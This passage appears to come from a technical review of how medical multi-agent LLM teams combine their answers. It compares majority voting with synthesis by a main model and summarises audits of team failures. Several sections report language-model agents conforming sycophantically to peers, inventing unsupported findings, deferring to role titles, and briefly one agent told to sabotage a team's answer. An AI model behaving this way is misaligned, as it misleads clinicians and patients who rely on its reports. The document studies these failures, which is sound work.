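|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini (OpenAI) alone | 31.8% | 53.1% | 32.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google) alone | 37.6% | 56.4% | 20.0% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet (Anthropic) alone | 29.4% | 55.4% | 19.4% |
| Three o4-mini | 32.7% | 52.3% | 35.8% |
| Three Gemini | 36.6% | 51.9% | 33.9% |
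| Three Claude | 33.3% | 57.1% | 32.7% |
| One of each | 39.3% | 61.4% | 36.4% |

The mixed team came first in every column, but some of the margins are tiny. On DiagnosisArena it beat three copies of o4-mini by one case. On RareBench it ranked the right diagnosis first in about nine more cases than Gemini alone. Its lead is more convincing when the right diagnosis only has to appear in the top ten, which it did in about 21 more cases than for the best one-company team. Mixing models from different companies seems to help a team list the right diagnosis, but it is less clear that it helps the team choose among the candidates.

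Three copies of Gemini did worse on RareBench than Gemini alone, as one might expect if copies reinforce one another's errors. On DiagnosisArena, however, the Gemini and Claude teams improved by more than 13 points, to about the level of o4-mini alone. Some of that improvement may come from o4-mini itself, which supervised every team and wrote the final lists. Yuan and colleagues also tried other supervisors on 40 of the rare-disease cases. The o4-mini team rose from 15% to 32.5% when Gemini supervised it, so the supervisor evidently matters a lot. The mixed team still led under all three supervisors, with 40% to 42.5%.

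None of these teams voted, and Yuan and colleagues didn't test a vote among the same three models. Their results support the idea that different models have different knowledge, which would help a vote as well as a discussion.

### What a vote keeps and what it loses

A vote keeps disagreement between models visible. One RareBench patient had stretch marks, high blood fats and signs of kidney damage. Working alone, o4-mini correctly put a scarring disease of the kidney's filters first, while Gemini put an inherited storage disease first and Claude a hormone disorder. A vote on those answers would have been a three-way tie, an obvious warning to a doctor. In the mixed team's discussion, o4-mini began with the right diagnosis but dropped it after receiving the other models' responses, and the final list did not include it.

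The size of the majority also indicates how likely it is to be right. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (2026) gives a formula for independent agents with accuracy p that choose between two answers. If one answer leads by d votes, the probability that it is right is 1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^d). With three agents that are each 70% accurate, a unanimous answer is right 92.7% of the time, while a 2–1 majority is right 70% of the time, the same as one agent alone.

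The first of these figures doesn't hold when the agents' answers are correlated. If the three agents share one draw in 60% of cases, as in the earlier example, a unanimous result is right only 74.5% of the time. Unanimity among copies of one model is therefore a poor reason to be confident in a diagnosis, although a split among them is still a good reason for caution.

The other advantage is that anyone with the ballots and the voting rule can recompute the result and see which vote, if cast differently, would have changed it. The count is therefore reproducible, although the votes themselves may change from run to run.

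Counting votes discards the reasons behind them. Suppose a nurse had found a large difference in blood pressure between the man's arms, and only the surgeon's report mentioned it. With the likelihood ratio used earlier, that finding would make dissection more likely than embolism. The vote would still be 2–1 for embolism, even if the other two agents had relied only on the long flight. Weighting votes by confidence could help if the surgeon's confidence reflected the strength of the finding, but the software cannot check whether it does.

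The standard rules also treat all errors as equally harmful. Suppose that mistaking a dissection for an embolism does ten times as much harm as the opposite mistake. If those are the only two possibilities, the system should act as if the man has a dissection whenever the probability of one exceeds 1/11, or about 9%. One vote in three would probably justify a scan before anyone gives him blood thinners. A designer can build this into the tally, for instance by ordering a scan after even a single vote for dissection, but has to do so in advance for every dangerous disease.

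## Having the main model synthesise the reports

The main model reads the case and all the evidence reports, then writes a single diagnosis based on the reasons in them. A blood pressure difference mentioned only in the surgeon's report can therefore outweigh the two votes against dissection.

A model or team can also do other things with several reports, which are easy to mistake for synthesis:

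- Summarising shortens the reports without settling anything. A good summary would state that the lung specialist favours embolism and the surgeon favours dissection, and stop there.
- Judging picks one of the answers on offer. In one set-up from *DeliberationBench* (2026), five models each write a draft, and a judge model compares the drafts and returns the best one. If all five are wrong, so is the result.
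- Debating has agents reply to one another before anyone decides. In another set-up from the same benchmark, an agent defends each draft with an opening statement, rebuttals and a closing argument, and a judge then picks the winner.

Unlike a judge, a synthesiser can reach a conclusion that none of the reports contains. Suppose the lung specialist found no sign of a clot in the man's legs and the surgeon found equal blood pressure in both arms. Each finding makes one of the two diagnoses less likely, so a synthesiser could conclude that a heart attack deserves more attention.

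### The last step of ConfAgents

The specialists in ConfAgents work separately, without discussion. When they finish, the main model receives the case, its own first judgement and the specialists' analyses in a single prompt. Zhao and colleagues list six things for it to consider: whether most analyses agree, how sound their reasoning is, which option has the strongest evidence, whether the first answer fits that evidence, how to resolve contradictions, and which answer is most coherent overall. The model returns one answer letter, a confidence level of high, medium or low, and an explanation.

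These six considerations have no fixed weights. If most analyses favour embolism but the strongest finding favours dissection, the main model has to choose between them, and it may choose differently on another run. Unlike the ballots in a vote, the model's explanation may not reflect what produced the answer. A main model that simply followed the majority would also be following its instructions, since the first consideration is how many analyses favour each diagnosis.

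Counting the specialists' votes would mean little in the system Zhao and colleagues describe, because each specialist investigates an assigned hypothesis. Suppose the main model assigns dissection to both vascular surgery and cardiology, but embolism only to lung medicine. If every specialist finds support for its own hypothesis, dissection wins by two to one only because more specialties deal with it. The published prompts, however, have every specialist weigh all the options and return one letter, which software could count. Zhao and colleagues could therefore have compared synthesis with a tally of the same specialists' answers with almost no extra work, but every version they tested kept the synthesis step.

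The closest comparison in ConfAgents is with ReConcile, whose agents discuss a question and then take a confidence-weighted vote. On MedQA, ConfAgents scored 75.7% and ReConcile 66.1% with DeepSeek-V3 as the base model, but with GPT-4o the scores were 80.2% and 78.1%. ConfAgents can also search a medical manual, so even the larger gap is weak evidence about synthesis.

In a blind comparison on 16 questions, 14 MD and PhD students in medicine and related fields preferred ConfAgents' answers to those of three other teams 95.5% of the time. Yet on the two question sets involved, ConfAgents was at most about four points more accurate than the best of those teams, so the students were probably responding largely to how the answers were written. This is a reason for caution, because a well-written synthesis can make a wrong diagnosis more convincing.

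### What has to be true for synthesis to help

The argument for synthesis over voting rests on four premises:

1. The reports contain useful information that the votes leave out.
2. The main model can tell strong evidence from weak evidence.
3. It does not simply keep its first opinion or defer to a specialist's title.
4. The reports are accurate.

Reports contain more information than votes, but the extra information helps only if some of it points to the right answer when the majority is wrong. Zhao, Aggarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The Majority is not always right*, measured how often that happens in mathematics. They had a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, attempt each problem from a US competition eight times. The most common answer was right 45.9% of the time, but at least one of the eight was right 61.4% of the time. A reader who always picked a correct answer when there was one could have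 beaten the vote by more than 15 points. The possible gain is smaller when the agents reason alike. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge*, acknowledge that their method has little information to use when the agents' reasoning is nearly identical or they all make the same mistake. This is a real risk for specialists that share a base model and a medical manual.

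One can test the second premise by giving a model the same solutions that went into the vote, as Zhao, Aggarwal and colleagues did with Qwen3-1.7B. They instructed it to review the eight solutions, correct mistakes and combine useful ideas. Across four competitions, it averaged 41.5%, slightly below the 42.4% for majority voting. A copy of the model that they trained for this task on about 40,000 problems with known answers reached 46.5%. The solutions contained useful information, but the model needed training to use it well.

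Training only on problems where the majority was wrong gave an average of 41.7%, hardly better than no training. The best results came from adding some problems where the majority was right. The main models in ConfAgents and CAMP have no such training, only prompts. A larger model may weigh evidence better than this very small one, but even the small one, untrained, did better than voting when the solutions were poor. When Zhao, Aggarwal and colleagues turned off step-by-step thinking for the eight attempts, untrained synthesis averaged 18.7% and voting 12.4%.

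A team that recognises its expert may still weaken the expert's answer. Pappu, El and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back*, had teams of four models discuss questions for four rounds and then vote. On five sets of hard questions, the teams scored 6.3% to 41.1% lower, in relative terms, than their expert member. They still scored lower when told which member was the expert. In the transcripts, teams looked for a middle ground between expert and non-expert views, and those that compromised more did worse. This evidence is indirect because the teams had no main model to write a synthesis. But compromise would be dangerous for the man with chest pain, since even a cautious dose of blood thinners could harm him if he has a dissection.

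The third premise is at risk because ConfAgents shows the main model its own first answer again just before the final decision. The main model evidently changes that answer sometimes, since its accuracy is ten points higher than when it works alone, but the gain doesn't show how often it wrongly kept a first answer that the reports contradicted. The main model may also give too much weight to the specialists' titles. *Auditing medical multi-agent AI reveals risks of false consensus* (Zhu, Gu and colleagues, 2025) examined six medical team systems and found reliance on role authority in 28.8% of cases. A developer can test for the first problem by hiding the first answer, and for the second by swapping the specialists' titles while leaving their reports unchanged, to see whether the diagnosis changes.

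The fourth premise matters more for synthesis than for voting. Suppose the surgeon agent invents the difference in blood pressure. In a vote, this affects only one of three ballots, and embolism still wins. A synthesiser, however, may take it as the most decisive finding in the reports and choose dissection. If one true finding can overrule two opinions, so can a false one. The compromising teams had an advantage here, because Pappu and colleagues found that they lost little accuracy when one member was told to sabotage the answer. Training a synthesiser to back a lone expert could therefore make it more vulnerable to a single bad report.

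### Votes first, arguments when the votes conflict

Lu and colleagues' system, CAMP, uses synthesis only where its specialists contradict one another. The main model first accepts or rejects each candidate diagnosis. Every specialist then votes to keep or refuse it, or abstains. Each vote comes with a quotation from the patient's notes, a confidence score and a short argument.

Abstention is useful because a specialist may know nothing relevant. An addiction specialist has little to contribute on a narrowed neck artery, and forcing it to choose would add noise to the count. Software then sends each diagnosis down one of three routes, depending on the votes:

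| Votes of the three specialists | Route | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 3 keep, or 2 keep and 1 abstains | consensus | CAMP accepts the diagnosis |
| 3 refuse, or 2 refuse and 1 abstains | consensus | CAMP rejects the diagnosis |
| 2 or 3 abstain | fallback | the main model's first judgement stands |
| at least 1 keeps and at least 1 refuses | conflict | the main model reads the arguments and decides |

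Lu and colleagues resolve conflicts by what they call arbitration. The main model rereads the patient's notes, along with each specialist's vote, quotation, confidence and argument. It is instructed to check the quotations against the notes and disregard claims it can't verify. This gives CAMP some protection against invented findings, but not against false medical knowledge, such as a wrong claim about how often a dissection causes a difference in blood pressure.

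CAMP's consensus route only counts votes, so if two specialists vote to keep embolism and the third abstains, it accepts the diagnosis without weighing their arguments. Arbitration can therefore correct a mistaken majority only if at least one specialist voted the other way. CAMP also decides each diagnosis separately, so it could accept both embolism and dissection for the man with chest pain, or neither. That suits the hospital records it was built for, where a patient may have up to three correct diagnoses, but an emergency team would still need a rule for what to do first.

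Lu and colleagues illustrate arbitration with a case of suspected mastitis, an inflammation of the breast. Two specialists rejected the diagnosis because the patient had no signs of inflammation in the rest of the body and imaging showed no abscess or mass. An infectious disease specialist supported it because the breast was red and swollen. The main model correctly accepted the diagnosis, on the grounds that redness and swelling were direct signs of mastitis, whereas an abscess or fever would appear only later.

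The reasoning about the abscess is sound, because if early mastitis seldom causes one, not finding an abscess barely lowers the probability of mastitis. But the main model overstated the evidence when it called the redness and swelling definitive, since other breast diseases, including some cancers, can look the same. The same argument could therefore lead to a wrong diagnosis in another patient.

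Arbitration looks more like a vote in the case of the man who became unsteady after drinking vodka. The specialists had to decide whether alcohol was the likely cause. The neurologist and the addiction specialist kept the diagnosis. The vascular surgeon rejected it, arguing that the man stumbled to the right, the same side as the blocked artery. The main model accepted alcohol as the cause, which matched the hospital's diagnosis. Its main reason was the timing of the drinks, but it also cited the two specialists' agreement and the surgeon's confidence of only 0.6. A confidence-weighted vote would have used the same two facts. Lu and colleagues chose these cases as illustrations, so we can't infer from them how often arbitration overturns a majority or how often it is right to do so.

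### CAMP's results against voting

The table compares aggregation methods on the 2,000 hospital records used earlier to test CAMP's specialist roles. It includes the majority vote among identical agents from that test and adds a plain judge, a separate model call that chooses between the candidate predictions.

| Base model | Measure | Majority vote | Plain judge | CAMP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B | F1 score | 85.8 | 83.1 | 87.5 |
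| | exactly right lists | 66.6% | 57.4% | 67.1% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | F1 score | 74.0 | 76.0 | 82.2 |
| | exactly right lists | 58.6% | 47.9% | 63.2% |
| Gemma-3-27B | F1 score | 78.2 | 82.2 | 85.1 |
| | exactly right lists | 58.1% | 56.2% | 64.2% |

CAMP beat voting on both measures with all three models. With Llama, it got only 11 more lists exactly right out of 2,000, and it processed about 15,500 tokens per record, compared with voting's 6,300. With Gemma, two other team methods had slightly higher F1 scores than CAMP.

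With all three models, the plain judge produced fewer exactly correct lists than voting did, by between 2 and 11 points. With two of them, though, it had a higher F1 score. This can happen because F1 gives partial credit, and the judge's lists were closer to the truth on average but more often had one diagnosis too many or too few. Having a model make the decision is not enough to beat a vote, so CAMP's lead must come from something more specific.

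The comparison can't show which part of CAMP accounts for the difference in results, because CAMP differs from the vote in its roles, prompts and option to abstain as well as in its fallback and arbitration. A cleaner test would keep CAMP's specialists and their votes but settle each conflict by majority, using the main model's first judgement to break ties. Lu and colleagues could run this test on the votes they have already collected, without new model calls. Neither CAMP nor ConfAgents includes a comparison in which only the aggregation step changes.

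### Rescued and spoiled majorities

When such a comparison does exist, simple accounting settles whether synthesis beats voting. Synthesis gains a case when it rescues a wrong majority, by replacing its diagnosis with the right one. It loses a case when it spoils a right majority. Overall:

gain over voting = (share of wrong majorities × rescue rate) − (share of right majorities × spoiling rate)

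Suppose the majority is wrong in 20% of cases, and that synthesis corrects 30% of those but overturns 10% of the right majorities. It gains 0.20 × 30% = 6 points and loses 0.80 × 10% = 8 points, so it does 2 points worse than voting. Right majorities are four times as common as wrong ones here, so the correction rate would have to be more than four times the overturning rate for synthesis to beat voting, and it is only three times as high.

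Synthesis helps more on harder cases if the same two rates apply. If the majority were wrong in 40% of cases, the gain would be 12 − 6 = 6 points. A gate that sends mostly difficult cases to the team would then increase the gain from synthesis as well as save time. However, the rates may be worse on difficult cases, because the main model's own knowledge is also weakest there.

Yang and colleagues measured both rates on school mathematics problems, using small open models. A plain judge corrected 6.7% of the wrong majorities in which some agent had the right answer, and overturned 10.4% of the right ones. Their own method, AgentAuditor, corrected 65.4% and overturned 2.7%. It splits each agent's reasoning into steps, merges the steps that match, and finds where the agents diverge. A model trained for this then compares only the next few steps in each line of reasoning. Its training examples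 include right answers from both majorities and minorities, so it can't succeed by always choosing the majority or always choosing the minority.

The AgentAuditor experiments replace only the final aggregation step, a kind of test that the medical systems lack. Across four team designs and four sets of mathematics and general-knowledge questions, voting averaged 56.3%, the plain judge 55.8% and AgentAuditor 59.5%. In the case of the man with chest pain, the main model would similarly set aside everything the specialists agree on, such as the sudden pain and the inconclusive heart tracing. It would compare only the steps where they diverge, for example from "long flight" to embolism and from "unequal blood pressure" to dissection. The gain may not carry over to medicine, because medical arguments are harder to check than arithmetic.

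### Deciding when to overturn a majority

Two methods from 2026 follow the majority vote by default and use a calculation to decide when to overrule it. *Minority Sentinel* (He, Qiao and colleagues, 2026) collected debates among three models from different companies on 1,754 questions. On 686 of them, the debate ended in a 2–1 split, and the dissenter was right in 175 of those cases (25.5%).

He and colleagues first had GPT-4o read the full debates and decide which side was right. It made 70 correct changes to the majority's answer and 94 harmful ones, which lowered overall accuracy by 1.4 points. These figures may slightly overstate the damage, because they count the majority as right in all of the other 511 splits, but both sides can be wrong when a question has more than two options.

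Minority Sentinel replaces that judge with a small classifier built from decision trees. The classifier receives 22 facts about each debate, such as how often agents changed their answers, whether the dissenter brought in new arguments, and how highly GPT-4o rated each side's reasoning. It estimates the probability that the dissenter is right, and the software overturns the majority only if that probability exceeds a threshold. This corrected 39 wrong majority answers and overturned 9 right ones, a gain of 1.7 points. The judge corrected nearly twice as many wrong answers but overturned about ten times as many right ones.

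He and colleagues chose a separate threshold for each question set, using the same predictions they then used to measure the gain. With a single threshold for all sets, also chosen after seeing the results, the gain was 1.1 points. All 11 changes on arithmetic problems were correct, but 7 of the 23 on science and technology questions were harmful. None of the six sets was medical, but diagnosis is probably more like the science questions than the arithmetic, because a wrong argument can sound well informed.

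*When Does Delegation Beat Majority?* (Sakai, Song and Larson, 2026) presents a method that needs neither training nor known answers. A small model answers each question 128 times, and the software divides the answers into 16 groups of eight. Each group puts part of its vote on its most common answer and passes the rest to groups with similar written reasoning. A group keeps most of its vote when its eight answers agree and passes on more when they are divided. The groups that receive votes pass on part of them, and this repeats until all the votes have been assigned to answers.

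On 12,032 questions from MMLU-Pro, this delegation method scored 42.2% and majority voting 40.7%. The difference came from the 8,099 questions without a very large majority, where delegation corrected 366 of voting's wrong answers and replaced 185 of its right answers with wrong ones. Some of the 366 may simply have been ties that delegation broke, since Sakai and colleagues scored every tied majority vote as wrong.

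They also derived the condition under which delegation overturns a majority in a simplified version with two camps. Suppose n voters split into a majority of k and a minority of m. Each majority voter keeps a share a of its vote, and a share c of what it passes on goes to the other camp. For minority voters, the shares are a′ and c′. The minority wins if

n × [c(1 − a)/a − c′(1 − a′)/a′] > k − m

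For the man with chest pain, suppose the lung specialist and the cardiologist vote for embolism and the surgeon votes for dissection, so that n = 3 and k − m = 1. The surgeon keeps 0.8 of its vote and must pass the rest to the other two, so c′ = 1. Each of the other two passes the surgeon half of what it doesn't keep, so c = 0.5. If they each keep 0.5 of their votes, the left side is 3 × (0.5 − 0.25) = 0.75, and embolism wins. If their confidence is lower and they keep only 0.4, the left side is 3 × (0.75 − 0.25) = 1.5, and dissection wins.

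The formula doesn't take into account which diagnosis is correct. If the lung specialist and the cardiologist consistently blame the long flight when asked repeatedly, they keep most of their votes, and embolism wins even if the man has a dissection. Sakai and colleagues describe an engineering question where the formula led to the wrong answer because the model was more consistent when it gave that answer.

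We can calculate from the published counts how often the majority must be wrong for each method to beat voting. To find the break-even share of wrong majorities, divide the rate at which the method overturns correct majorities by the sum of that rate and the rate at which it corrects wrong ones.

| Method | Wrong majorities rescued | Right majorities spoiled | Break-even share | Actual share of wrong majorities |
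|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o as judge (He and colleagues) | 40.0% | 18.4% | 31.5% | 25.5% |
| Minority Sentinel (He and colleagues) | 22.3% | 1.8% | 7.3% | 25.5% |
| Delegation (Sakai and colleagues) | 6.3% | 8.2% | 56.5% | 72.0% |

Delegation changes correct majority answers to wrong ones at a higher rate than it corrects wrong ones. It still raised overall accuracy because the small model's majority answer was wrong on 72% of these questions. At the same rates, a strong medical model whose majority answers are mostly correct would probably lose accuracy.

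A hospital could calculate these rates for its own system from the specialists' votes, the final answers and the confirmed diagnoses. It should also weight each change by the harm involved. Suppose synthesis corrects two cases in which the majority had mistaken a dissection for an embolism, but changes six correct diagnoses of embolism to dissection. It then makes four more errors than the majority vote. But if missing a dissection again counts as ten times as harmful as the opposite mistake, synthesis has prevented 20 units of harm and caused 6.

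## When agreement among agents is not confirmation

Voting and synthesis both treat agreement among specialists as evidence. If the lung specialist answers "embolism" and the cardiologist gives the same answer, the diagnosis seems more reliable than it did with one opinion. How much more reliable it is depends on how the cardiologist reached that answer.

Independent confirmation is a second judgement that re-examines the case and could have come out otherwise. The cardiologist provides it by going back to the man's record and weighing the findings for embolism and dissection, in a way that might have led to dissection. Agents can also end up with the same answer by routes that add little:

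- Repetition: an agent restates its own or another agent's view without looking at the case again.
- Deference: an agent adopts an answer because of who gave it or how many others gave it.
- Compromise: the agents settle on an answer that all of them can accept, although the evidence did not lead them there.

The agreement about the patient with stretch marks and kidney damage, whose correct diagnosis o4-mini dropped during a discussion, looks like a compromise. By the second round, Yuan and colleagues' mixed team had converged on lipodystrophy, a disorder of body fat. None of the three models had ranked it first when working alone, and Claude had ranked it third.

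The likelihood ratio, used earlier for clinical findings, also measures what an agreement is worth:

P(second agent agrees | first answer is right) / P(second agent agrees | first answer is wrong)

Suppose the first answer has a 75% chance of being right, or odds of 3 to 1. A reviewer that accepts 90% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones is three times as likely to accept a right answer as a wrong one, so its agreement triples the odds to 9 to 1, a probability of 90%. A reviewer that accepts 95% of right answers and 85% of wrong ones raises the probability only to 77%, and one that accepts every answer leaves it at 75%.

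Agreement that does not come from independent checking is false consensus, even when the shared answer is right. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses the term more narrowly, for agents that agree on a wrong conclusion and reinforce it, and distinguishes two causes. The first is that the agents run on the same or similar models and make the same mistakes, as described earlier for votes. The second is conformity. Developers train language models to be agreeable to users, and in a team this can make them drift towards the answer the other agents seem to favour. Preventing conformity would not stop similar models from making the same mistakes.

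### An audit of six team systems

Zhu and colleagues looked for false consensus in the logs of six systems: MedAgents, MDAgents, ReConcile, ColaCare, HealthcareAgent and Multi-Agent Conversation. The 2026 revision of their audit, MedAgentAudit, uses three sets of text questions and three sets of questions about medical images. All agents in a team ran on the same base model. The audit had three stages:

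1. GPT-5.2 read 720 of 3,600 logs and described the errors in the collaboration. Two clinical experts condensed these descriptions into ten types of failure.
2. Two experts independently checked 360 further logs. Their agreement averaged a kappa of 0.76, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, and they found no failure outside the ten types.
3. A different model, Gemini-3-Flash, audited new consultations on 14,400 cases. At fixed steps it read the discussion so far and judged whether a particular failure had occurred, without intervening.

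| Phase | Failure | Share of audited cases |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the case | An agent reports a finding that the case does not support | 16.6% |
| | An agent ignores or misuses the material it was given, such as an image | 4.6% |
| Discussion | The assigned roles do not fit the task | 22.7% |
| | An agent answers without its role's specialist knowledge | 42.7% |
| | An agent repeats first views without adding or correcting anything | 98.4% |
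| | Contradictory claims remain unresolved | 9.3% |
| Decision | A wrong majority displaces a correct minority view | 5.1% |
| | The decision defers to a role title or an authoritative style | 28.8% |
| | The decision overlooks contradictions between the agents' reasons | 5.5% |
| | The judgement changes between rounds without new information | 18.5% |

The denominators vary because not every system has every step. MDAgents gave about four fifths of its questions to a single agent, so those questions had no collaboration to audit. The first row is based on 12,451 cases and the last on only 545.

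To validate the auditor, Zhu and colleagues had three clinical experts judge 20 steps it had flagged and 20 it had not for each failure type. The auditor's average F1 score was 0.845. The experts rejected 48 of the 200 flags and found 6 failures among the 200 unflagged steps. Because about a quarter of the flags were false, most of the rates in the table are probably too high. For deference, the experts upheld 13 of 20 flags and found no missed cases, which suggests a true rate closer to 19% than 29%.

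Unsupported findings may be an exception. The experts found 2 missed cases among 20 unflagged steps, and since the auditor left about 90% of all steps unflagged, misses at that rate would outnumber its false alarms. These corrections are rough because 20 steps is a small sample. The experts also disagreed more about some decision failures, with a kappa between 0.41 and 0.50 for displaced minorities, deference and overlooked contradictions, compared with 0.61 to 0.76 for the other seven types.

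The averages combine very different conditions. Unsupported findings occurred in 5% of text cases and 29% of image cases, and deference occurred in 14% and 44%, respectively. The base model mattered at least as much. On text questions, the auditor flagged deference in 3.1% of cases with GPT-5.2 and 34.0% with Qwen-3, a much smaller model. A hospital that runs its team on a strong model and gives it written records should not expect the overall rates in the table. Gemini-3-Flash was also one of the audited base models, so comparisons between it and the other models need some caution.

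### What the 98% figure measures

The 98.4% rate for repetition is partly due to the counting method, since one repetition by one agent is enough to flag a whole case. The rate per audited step was 86.9%. In HealthcareAgent, three supervisors review each first analysis, and the auditor flagged 69.7% of these reviews. If the three reviews were flagged independently, at least one would be flagged in 1 − 0.303³ = 97.2% of cases, close to the 95.7% that Zhu and colleagues report.

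Repeating a correct view is also not an error, and a reviewer who rechecks a correct diagnosis and finds nothing to add may look much like one who never checked. The five systems audited for repetition answered about 89% of the MedQA questions correctly, yet the auditor flagged repetition in 99.0% of those cases.

How much agreement should raise confidence in a diagnosis depends on how much more often agents repeat right views than wrong ones. Zhu and colleagues report repetition rates by system, dataset and model, but not by whether the repeated view was right. Their datasets allow a rough estimate. The auditor flagged 91.0% of steps for repetition on MedQA and 85.7% on MedXpertQA, a set of expert-level questions that the same systems answered correctly only about 42% of the time. If the two datasets differ only in how often the first view is right, and final accuracy approximates this,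 then agents would repeat about 92% of right views and 81% of wrong ones. Agreement would then have a likelihood ratio of 1.14, which would raise the probability of a diagnosis from 75% to about 77%.

Both assumptions are crude, but the estimate fits one of the published cases. The question there was whether ultrasound guidance improves on anatomical landmarks for a procedure on a neck vein. The study found no difference in 188 patients and a benefit in the other 52, so the right answer was "maybe". A radiology agent kept repeating the contrast between the subgroups without addressing what it meant for the study as a whole.

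In another log, the reviewer did go back to the evidence, a study of placing breathing tubes in a helicopter. It asked whether 30 attempts were enough to dismiss two cases in which the tube had gone into the oesophagus. If it had then agreed with the first answer, its agreement would have provided some confirmation.

### Specialists in name and agreement in letter

MedAgents once recruited a radiologist, an internist and a surgeon to discuss a microscope slide of cervical tissue, but no pathologist, the specialist who reads such slides. In a hospital, agreement among those three doctors would be weak evidence for a diagnosis. It is less clear how much the missing pathologist matters when the agents are copies of one model, because a role prompt adds no medical knowledge. The audit records that the roles did not fit, but not whether better ones would have changed the answer.

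This failure was also concentrated in cases with pathology images, where roles did not fit 78.7% of the time, compared with 7.4% and 2.5% in the two sets of radiology images and 14% to 16% in the text sets. Rates of missing specialist knowledge are harder to interpret because ReConcile and Multi-Agent Conversation assign no specialties. Among the systems that do, the rate was 51.8% for ColaCare, 42.5% for MedAgents and 18.3% for MDAgents. The experts upheld only 12 of the 20 flags they checked for missing specialist knowledge.

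In another case, three specialists all chose option E but justified it with incompatible rules for staging cancer in the lymph nodes. The agent that wrote the synthesis described the differences as terminological. A tally would have recorded a unanimous vote. The rules could not all be correct, so at least one specialist reached E for a wrong reason, whether or not E was the right answer. The same rules could lead to different stages for another patient.

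A fixed rule about which agent to trust cannot replace checking the evidence either. When a team discussed a CT scan of the pelvis, two specialists kept answer A, but the synthesis followed the agent labelled as a radiologist and chose B. In a case about a brain scan, a radiology agent correctly identified enlarged ventricles, the fluid-filled spaces in the brain, but the synthesis followed two agents that had called them normal. Always trusting the radiologist would have corrected the second decision, but the auditor flagged the first decision for doing that.

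The 5.1% rate for displaced minorities is low partly because its denominator includes all the cases in which no minority was right. MedAgents answered 640 of its 2,395 cases wrongly, and the auditor flagged a displaced minority in 157. This failure could therefore account for up to a quarter of the system's errors, or about a sixth if 30% of the flags are false, as in the experts' sample.

### Whether more rounds make it worse

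The auditor flagged deference in 35.3% of syntheses in the first round, 63.2% in the second and 68.8% in the third. Overlooked contradictions rose even more steeply, from 3.4% to 53.2% and then 69.8%. Displaced minority views rose from about 4% in the first round to between 17% and 19% in later rounds. Synthesis therefore seems to become less critical as a discussion goes on.

But later rounds contain mainly disputed cases, because systems such as MedAgents stop when the agents agree. In MedAgents, 240 of 2,395 cases reached a second round. Disputed cases offer more chances to overlook a contradiction or displace a minority than undisputed ones, so both rates would rise even if the model handled every round the same way.

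The same selection could explain the rise in deference in MedAgents, from 42.4% in the first round to 69.6% in the second. If the rate for the 240 disputed cases was already 69.6% in the first round, a rate of 39.4% for the other 2,155 would produce the observed first-round average. That is a plausible difference between disputed and undisputed cases, so the rate could have risen without any change in the agents' behaviour. Comparing the two rounds for the same 240 cases, using the logs Zhu and colleagues have published, would show whether behaviour changed.

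### What carries over to ConfAgents

None of the six audited systems was built around retrieval, and Zhu and colleagues caution that systems with retrieval may fail in other ways. The failure rates from the audit therefore do not transfer directly to ConfAgents, which uses retrieval. Its specialists also do not discuss cases with each other, so they have no later turn in which to repeat another specialist's view.

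The main model could still defer to a specialist's title in its synthesis. HealthcareAgent also makes its decision in one final step, and the auditor flagged deference in only 10.6% of its cases. However, that system has a general doctor and supervisors for ethics, emergencies and medical errors, so its final agent has fewer specialist titles to defer to. Retrieval is also unlikely to prevent unsupported findings, because these are misreadings of the patient's own case, which a manual does not cover. Another difference is that the gate sends mainly doubtful cases to the team, and the audit suggests that disputes, and the failures that come with them, are more common in such cases.

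### When debate turns right answers wrong

Discussion among agents sometimes lowers accuracy. Wynn, Satija and Hadfield (2025), in *Talk Isn't Always Cheap*, formed ten groups of three agents from GPT-4o-mini and two smaller models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. Each group voted on its members' first answers, then voted again after two rounds in which the agents read one another's reasoning. The table shows accuracy before and after the debate for four of the groups.

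| Group | Common sense | General knowledge | School mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three GPT-4o-mini | 75.6% → 74.8% | 81.4% → 82.2% | 94.0% → 94.4% |
| Three Llama | 63.0% → 58.6% | 61.6% → 57.8% | 87.6% → 84.2% |
| One Llama, two Mistral | 53.4% → 46.8% | 40.0% → 28.0% | 61.0% → 64.8% |
| One of each | 66.6% → 65.4% | 57.8% → 63.4% | 86.8% → 90.2% |

On the common-sense questions, debate lowered the accuracy of all ten groups, by 0.8 to 8 points. It lowered the accuracy of seven groups on general knowledge and four on mathematics. Many of the changes are within the margin of error, but the largest are not. After debating the general-knowledge questions, a group of one Llama and two Mistral agents scored 28.0%, below the 34.0% scored by a single Mistral agent. Wynn and colleagues found that agents often switched from right to wrong answers in response to their peers' reasoning.

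The prompt may have encouraged this, because it told the agents to use the others' reasoning "as additional advice" and give an updated answer. The models are also small and dated, none of the questions came from a clinical test, and three copies of the strongest model were hardly affected. The results show that debate can do harm, but they are weak evidence of how often it would do so in a team of current models. Conformity may also not be the only cause. *The Cost of Consensus* (2026) found that identical models did better when each corrected its own answer in isolation than when they debated without guidance. It identified sycophantic conformity as one of three ways in which messages from peers degraded the models' reasoning.

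### Keeping first opinions separate

The simplest remedy is to have every specialist commit to an answer before reading anyone else's. In Wynn and colleagues' experiment, a single Llama agent answered 55.6% of the general-knowledge questions correctly, and a vote on three separate first answers raised this to 61.6%. Debate then lowered accuracy to 57.8%, losing 3.8 of the 6 points gained.

Separate first opinions are not enough if the system later discards them. ColaCare, MedAgents and ReConcile all begin with separate analyses, yet the auditor still flagged repetition in nearly every case. A system should therefore record each agent's first answer and require any agent that changes its answer to name the finding that led to the change. It would then be easy to tell whether an agent switched from dissection to embolism because of a scan or because "the other specialists agree".

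In ConfAgents, the specialists work separately, but each starts from a hypothesis that the main model assigned. A stricter version would first give each specialist only the man's record, then show it the remaining diagnoses after it had answered.

### Adding an agent that objects

Wang, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Silence is Not Consensus*, instead added an agent whose job is to disagree. They named it the Catfish Agent, after the story that a catfish in a tank keeps the sardines moving. It is meant to prevent silent agreement, in which a team reaches its answer without discussion or criticism. On hard MedQA questions, this happened in 64% of MedAgents' cases and 61% of MDAgents' cases.

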